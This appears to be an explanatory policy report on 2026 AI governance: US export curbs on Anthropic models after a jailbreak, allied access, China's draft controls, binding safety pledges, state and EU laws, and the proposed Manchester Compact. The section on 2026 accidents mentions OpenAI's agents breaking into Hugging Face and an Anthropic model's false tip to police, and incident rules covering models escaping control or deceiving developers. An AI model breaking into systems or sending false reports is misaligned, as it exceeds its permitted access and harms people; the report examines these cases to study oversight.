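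On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted more harmless requests from programmers. Lutnick confirmed the decision on X and said the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
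|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | Anyone | The approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |
| September | Anyone | ENISA as well, for testing |

Anthropic also made promises to Washington that no foreign government has obtained. It will give designated officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and assign engineers to work beside the testers. It will notify them when it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, and supply computing power for government tests and research. These promises are voluntary and extend a testing relationship that was nearly two years old, so the order wasn't their only cause. But the order clearly prompted the new filter, which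 Anthropic built to stop the technique in the Amazon report.

The allies' role in ending the curbs is much less clear. Foreign governments may have helped, but there is no sign that they were decisive. Both sides' public explanations mention only the work on safeguards. The administration was also under pressure at home. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called Anthropic reckless for releasing Fable 5, but by the end of June he was warning that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Technology and security executives from several countries signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls.

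The episode showed that governments and developers had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Anthropic thinks the Amazon technique would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same. A shared scale might have prevented the June order, or at least forced officials to explain it. However, the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would be used to judge.

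### Ankara and the list of approved users

Bove wrote that Anthropic had restored the situation before the order, but that was not yet true for foreign members of Project Glasswing. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its international partners, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

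The next day the European Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic. In the meantime the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model from OpenAI. A second supplier is a sensible precaution against one company's decisions, but OpenAI gives little protection against decisions by the US government, which has authority over both companies.

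NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Citing Politico's reporting, Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, described allies as frustrated by the changes in American policy and demanding access, although the official programme would hardly mention the subject. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued on the record that AI was changing the threats facing the alliance and that NATO had to adapt. Access matters to a military alliance because an attacker can enter a shared network through the member with the weakest defences.

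According to Axios, the Emirati assistant foreign minister Omran Sharaf asked for strategic partners to help design the controls so that they all apply similar standards. Trump responded to such complaints by saying that the United States led everybody "by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way entrepreneurially. The allies still cooperated. In late June the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of AI hardware and critical minerals.

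By then the American government was influencing who got new models even without an export order. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group, saying the government had requested this. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, the company had "shared" the participants with the government, but Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved them. If OpenAI needed that approval, it was no longer free to choose the participants itself, as it would have been if it had only sent officials a list.

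CNBC's July report that the administration was dictating access goes further, but it rests on two unnamed sources. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Lutnick's letter of 26 June is the public evidence that best fits the sources' account, because its annex named the approved organisations. But he wrote it while the export controls were in force, so it does not prove that the practice continued after he lifted them.

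### The position in December 2026

Foreigners can again use Anthropic's general models, and the company released a stronger one, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. There seems to be no publicly known later order against foreign users of a public model.

Access to the restricted models is less certain. In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but the agency did not have the newer version 5.1, Techzine reported. 0dev's *Anthropic grants EU cybersecurity agency access to test restricted Mythos 5 model*, an unsigned summary on a little-known site, attributes the delay to White House restrictions and says they also kept Britain's institute from the latest Mythos. Losing that access would be a serious change for the institute, which has had the best access of any foreign tester so far, but the claim needs a better source. Some of ENISA's delay would have happened anyway,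 because the security arrangements were unfinished before the order.

The rules that might tell allies whether they qualify for access are secret. The White House had still not published its August framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not see the names of the trusted partners, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) had pointed out. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but RUSI notes that, by contrast, a published law sets out its powers. A foreign ministry that wants its hospitals or power companies on the American list cannot look up what would qualify them.

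### Why the company cannot keep its promise

Anthropic's offer to ENISA illustrates the sequence. A foreign body asks a company for access, and the company agrees because it wants customers, good relations or help in finding flaws. The home government then issues an order that takes effect immediately. The company stops, because honoring the agreement would break its own country's law. The foreign body now needs the home government's consent, which the company can request but not grant.

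The subject of the talks also changes. The Commission could discuss with Anthropic how to store a model safely, but it was planning a broader dialogue with Washington on chip supply chains, cybersecurity and frontier models, while insisting that its own laws were not negotiable. A tech envoy in Palo Alto can contribute little at that stage, because the official with the power to help works for the Commerce Department.

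RUSI concludes that companies can hardly be expected to keep consistent commitments to other countries under these conditions. Some still try to reassure foreign customers. In its European Digital Commitments, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A company can't honestly offer much more than that, but a lawsuit takes months, and Anthropic switched off its models within hours.

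Cutting off foreign access could harm AI safety most if it stopped developers from warning other governments about dangerous abilities. The June order concerned the use of two models and, read literally, applied to the British institute's staff, who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. American export controls can also cover technical information, so a future order could stop a developer from giving a foreign institute the details of a dangerous ability, even under an agreement such as Britain's or Australia's. Nothing suggests that the US government has tried this, and it would be foolish to keep an ally ignorant of a danger to shared networks.

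The power to cut off foreign access is also the strongest safety measure in this record. Within three days of a release, a government learned of a possible flaw and acted on it, and the company withdrew the model worldwide. No envoy or summit has obtained anything comparable. If the Amazon technique had been as dangerous as officials feared, the withdrawal would have made people in other countries safer too. The allies reasonably complain that they had no say in the decision, could not see the evidence and had nowhere to appeal.

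Several countries are trying to depend less on American companies. British firms including BAE Systems have announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed a package to build up European AI. Chile launched a Latin American model in February. These projects will take years to approach the frontier, if they ever do. The quicker option is to use a model with downloadable weights, which a foreign government cannot switch off. Many of the best such models are Chinese.

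### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would control deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

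The American order stopped foreigners from using a model that stayed on its maker's servers. The Chinese draft would instead restrict installation on foreign customers' own machines, the kind of use that gives them the most independence. A clinic in Nairobi could keep using a restricted Chinese model through a website, but the developer would need permission to install it on the clinic's computers. Beijing could presumably order a Chinese company to cut off online access too.

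China's procedure was more open than the American one in June, since companies and foreign customers can read the proposal before it becomes final. However, exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance, even though the proposal isn't final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Access to future open models is the largest uncertainty for countries that want an alternative to American companies. Under the draft, open-source exports would still need a license, though through a simplified process, and officials could grant licenses routinely or withhold them for the strongest models. A ministry that has already downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it whatever the final list contains, but it may need Beijing's consent to get the next version.

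## Can a company's promise to a government be made binding?

A government can make a company's promise binding, though not by treaty. It can write the promise into a contract or purchase agreement, a consumer agency can treat a false promise as deception, or a legislature can turn the promise into a duty for every company. The EU, California and New York have all made safety frameworks a legal duty, but developers still choose most of the limits in them.

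### Why a treaty is out of reach

Only states and international organisations can make treaties. The leading case on companies concerns an oil concession that Iran signed in 1933 with the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, a British firm that later became BP. Britain had taken an earlier dispute over the company's rights to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, and the League helped to bring about the 1933 contract. In 1951 Iran nationalised its oil industry, and Britain took the company's case to the International Court of Justice.

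In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co* (1952), the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to five that it could not hear Britain's case against Iran. Iran had accepted the court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties, so Britain argued that the company's oil concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments. The majority called it "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain was not a party to the contract, so neither government could claim anything from the other under it, and the League of Nations' part in the negotiations did not change that.

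The judges did not find that the contract was worthless or that Iran had been entitled to cancel it. They left the company to seek a remedy elsewhere. It sued a Japanese importer that had bought Iranian oil, and lost. The report of that case, *Anglo-Iranian Oil Company v Idemitsu Kosan Kabushiki Kaisha*, also treats the concession as an agreement under private law.

In 1951 a state broke its agreement with a company. Governments that deal with AI developers worry that the company will be the one to break its promise, but the same rule applies. If Anthropic never shared the findings it promised Australia, Australia could not sue it at the International Court of Justice, where only states can be parties. Australia would also have no claim against the United States, which promised nothing.

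### Contracts, purchases and public claims

A contract is the most direct alternative. Australia could have asked Anthropic to sign one requiring it to tell the country's AI Safety Institute within 72 hours if tests showed that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. For the contract to be binding, both sides must intend it to have legal force, and in common-law countries each must give the other something in return. For Australia, giving Anthropic access to secret test questions might be enough.

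Enforcing the clause would be harder than writing it. Courts usually compensate for lost money, and a government that received a warning three weeks late may have no financial loss to claim. The contract would need to set the compensation in advance or allow a judge to order the company to hand over the information. Australia might also struggle to get its own court's judgment enforced in San Francisco. The usual solution is arbitration, because courts in more than 170 countries will enforce an arbitrator's award under a 1958 convention. No clause would help if the US government ordered the company to withhold the information.

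A government can enforce a promise more easily when it's part of a purchase contract, because it can stop paying if the company breaks it. A health ministry that buys an AI model for its hospitals could insist on prompt notice of accidents, a right to test each new version, and a right to cancel. But these terms normally cover only the product the ministry is buying, and the most worrying model may be one that the company hasn't released. A small country may also have to accept the company's standard terms. Large buyers have more leverage, but they may use it to weaken safeguards, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons.

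Consumer-protection law deals with promises to the public. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook accepted an order to stop misleading them, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC's first case against a company often ends in an order like this, and the heavy fine comes only if the company breaks it.

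A safety framework is also a public statement, so a developer that claimed to have run tests it had skipped would be taking a legal risk. But a statement breaks consumer protection law only if it is precise enough to be false and matters to customers. A promise that a company "may consider" a pause is too vague to be shown broken. A company that openly changes its policy also has a good defence. There seems to be no public case of a regulator using such a law to enforce a pledge about frontier AI risk.

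A stock-market listing creates a similar risk for companies, because American investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus, which leaked in September 2026, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A prospectus can therefore make a company more careful about its safety claims than a memorandum does, but it protects shareholders, not foreign governments.

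### Why memoranda fall through

A memorandum of understanding usually falls outside all of these routes. The parties state in it that it has no legal effect, so it is not a contract. The government buys nothing under it. It is addressed to a ministry, so consumers are unlikely to rely on it, and a promise to "explore" something is very hard to break. Ministers can sign it without a vote in parliament, so it cannot create a law.

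Governments know that a memorandum isn't binding, and often prefer that. A memorandum is quick to negotiate, while a company's lawyers would spend months on a text that could be enforced against their client in court. A government that wants more could keep the memorandum and attach a short binding agreement on one subject. Australian officials prepared a confidentiality deed alongside their memorandum, and could have used the same kind of document for incident reports.

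The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has the same weakness, even though the companies and the government share a legal system. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the one-page text contains no consequences for ignoring it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Besides the outside auditors, the companies agreed to "robust internal controls" and independent board oversight. The FTC could in principle treat the signatures as claims to the public, but it would first have to show what "robust" means. It would also have to be willing to bring the case, and Basu describes the accord as Washington's decision to let the industry regulate itself.

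### Safety frameworks in three laws

Legislation binds companies whether or not they have promised anything. Three sets of rules now give legal force to much of what companies promised at Seoul.

| | EU: AI Act and code of practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Test the most capable models, then assess and reduce their systemic risks; signatories of the code do this through a safety framework | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
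| Reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Change in 2026 | The Commission gained the power to impose fines in August | The law took effect | Legislators brought the text closer to California's |

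The EU's AI Act never mentions safety frameworks. It requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has it. The code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office its safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report on the model's risks. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but kept the timetable for general-purpose models.

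California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10^26 calculations to train. It forbids these companies from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their own frameworks, which gives the state's attorney general a much clearer case than general consumer law would. But a company may still change its commitments by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, and nothing in the law seems to have prevented this.

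The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger than the final law. It forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%. By August 2026 a third state had enacted a law on safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI regulation.

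For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, while California could demand at most $1 million for one violation. But the European Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, and a smaller fine could matter more if a prosecutor actually seeks it.

### Would the new rules have caught the 2026 accidents?

California's definition of a critical safety incident probably doesn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents or Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The definition includes a model escaping its developer's control only if somebody dies or is injured, and the break-in hurt nobody. It also includes some cases in which a model deceives its own developer, and catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The false tip came nowhere near those levels.

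The EU's code comes closer because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model and gives companies five days to report them. But the code relies on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which legislators wrote for finished AI systems rather than the models inside them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that a purely literal reading could defeat the purpose of the reporting duty, and that the code supports a broader reading. No court has chosen between the two, so a developer's lawyers can still argue that the rule doesn't cover an accident during the developer's own testing.

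A better definition would cover near misses such as the Philadelphia tip. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from planes that almost collide.

### Did the summits lead to these laws?

The EU AI Act's duties for developers cannot have come from the Seoul summit, because member states gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the summit opened. Seoul is a plausible source for the EU's code of practice, though. Its drafters worked from the autumn of 2024 to the following July, while the Seoul signatories were publishing their frameworks, and the Act required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account. The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published before the summit are also plausible sources.

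California's rules also draw on an earlier bill, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. That bill already required a written safety protocol. It went further than SB 53 by also requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In the opening findings of SB 53, the narrower successor, the legislature noted that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. New York then brought its law closer to California's.

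*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, found that American and foreign rules repeatedly include the same measures, such as writing safety frameworks, publishing them and assessing risks. The most likely common source is companies' own practice. The EU had been working on a law since 2021, so some legislation would have come without the summits. But if developers hadn't already been writing frameworks, legislators might have chosen something quite different, such as licences or fixed limits on models' capabilities.

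### Do pledges bring laws or delay them?

Supporters of voluntary pledges can point to California. Companies tried out the frameworks for two years, which showed that the work was affordable and gave legislators a text to copy. Anthropic endorsed the bill. A company that already claims to perform a duty can hardly argue that the duty is impossible.

Opponents can cite the same history. The law that passed requires companies to do roughly what the best of them had already promised, and the stricter bills in both California and New York did not survive. Companies have also offered pledges in place of state rules. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as meeting California's requirements if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the one that tests its models.

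The pledges seem to have made legislation both easier to pass and weaker. In Congress, shocks have mattered more than pledges. According to LawAI, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to support a federal bill. She and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, produced a 269-page draft that would have overridden state AI laws. They introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, seven weeks after the draft appeared, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

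Under *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), licensed outside assessors would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate. This would improve on SB 53, under which a company can comply by following a poor framework. But Congress has not passed the bill. The White House's own proposal, also not enacted, would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). If Congress overrode the state laws and put little in their place, the United States would again be relying on companies' promises.

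### Britain and the Manchester Compact

The argument about delay is most pressing in Britain. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would turn their voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. The government then delayed the bill, reportedly in part to stay close to the new Trump administration. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. According to Business Quarter, Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated on 30 November that international principles should come first.

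Burnham wants those principles to take the form of a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would negotiate during its presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and quick to report incidents.
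- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third could become specific duties if the final text included deadlines and named who receives the reports. The first is harder to turn into a rule because nobody knows how to guarantee it. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

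Burnham's plan for an international agreement has some logic. Britain hosts Google DeepMind but few other leading developers, and an international agreement could cover a model that a company trains and uses only in California, which a national law could not easily do. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker in September.

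The obstacle is the G20's membership. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. The two have begun to talk directly. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That is encouraging, but a hotline is a much smaller commitment for Washington than a rule for American companies would be. G20 leaders also normally issue declarations, which have no legal force, so even a successful compact would need national laws to bind a developer.

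Britain could therefore work on a bill while it negotiates. A short bill could give the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models sold in Britain and require developers to report serious incidents. It would also give Burnham something to show other leaders, as the EU and California have. He has already accepted the principle of mandatory reporting for cyberattacks. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A water company would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but building the model would not by itself require the agent's developer to report it under the bill.

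### Companies that ask to be bound

Some of the most prominent calls for binding rules now come from AI companies. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress for mandatory testing, with penalties tied to global revenue that would rise for repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). It wanted state laws to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as strict. On 30 November its chief executive went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of development.

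*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives some of the details. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, so that people have time to examine the new model first. The government could block training or releases. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. OpenAI's founders published a memo the same day arguing for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans.

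Under a law, a company would not have to slow down while its rivals kept going, or risk breaking antitrust law by agreeing with them to slow down. Amodei also argues that only a legal mandate can make every company comply.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that large laboratories can spread the cost of audits and evaluators over one family of models, while businesses that build thousands of small custom models cannot. This objection is stronger against a law covering every developer than against one like California's, whose high threshold exempts small developers from its main duties. Advocates of AI safety reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that users can download and alter, so legislators will have to choose between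 exempting small firms and covering every risk.

Sacks's alternative is product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would pay for the damage their products cause, and no official would approve a model in advance. The EU is also adopting strict liability rules that cover software, starting on 9 December 2026. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but they pay only after the harm occurs. It is a poor remedy for a disaster that would cost more than the company owns, and it gives foreign governments no early warning.

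Other critics agree that AI needs rules but distrust the companies proposing them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company, Anthropic, is winning, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI have not designed. Their suspicion is healthy, but a proposal can serve a company's interests and still be right. A better test is whether the proposal would let officials stop that company. A power to block training would apply to Anthropic first, because it has the strongest public model.

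A third group thinks Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to control very capable systems, a question legislation can't settle.

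How much any of these plans would bind companies depends on the details. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would make testing by CAISI compulsory before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release it anyway if the testers missed their deadline. A company could then legally release a model before testing was finished because the government had hired too few testers.
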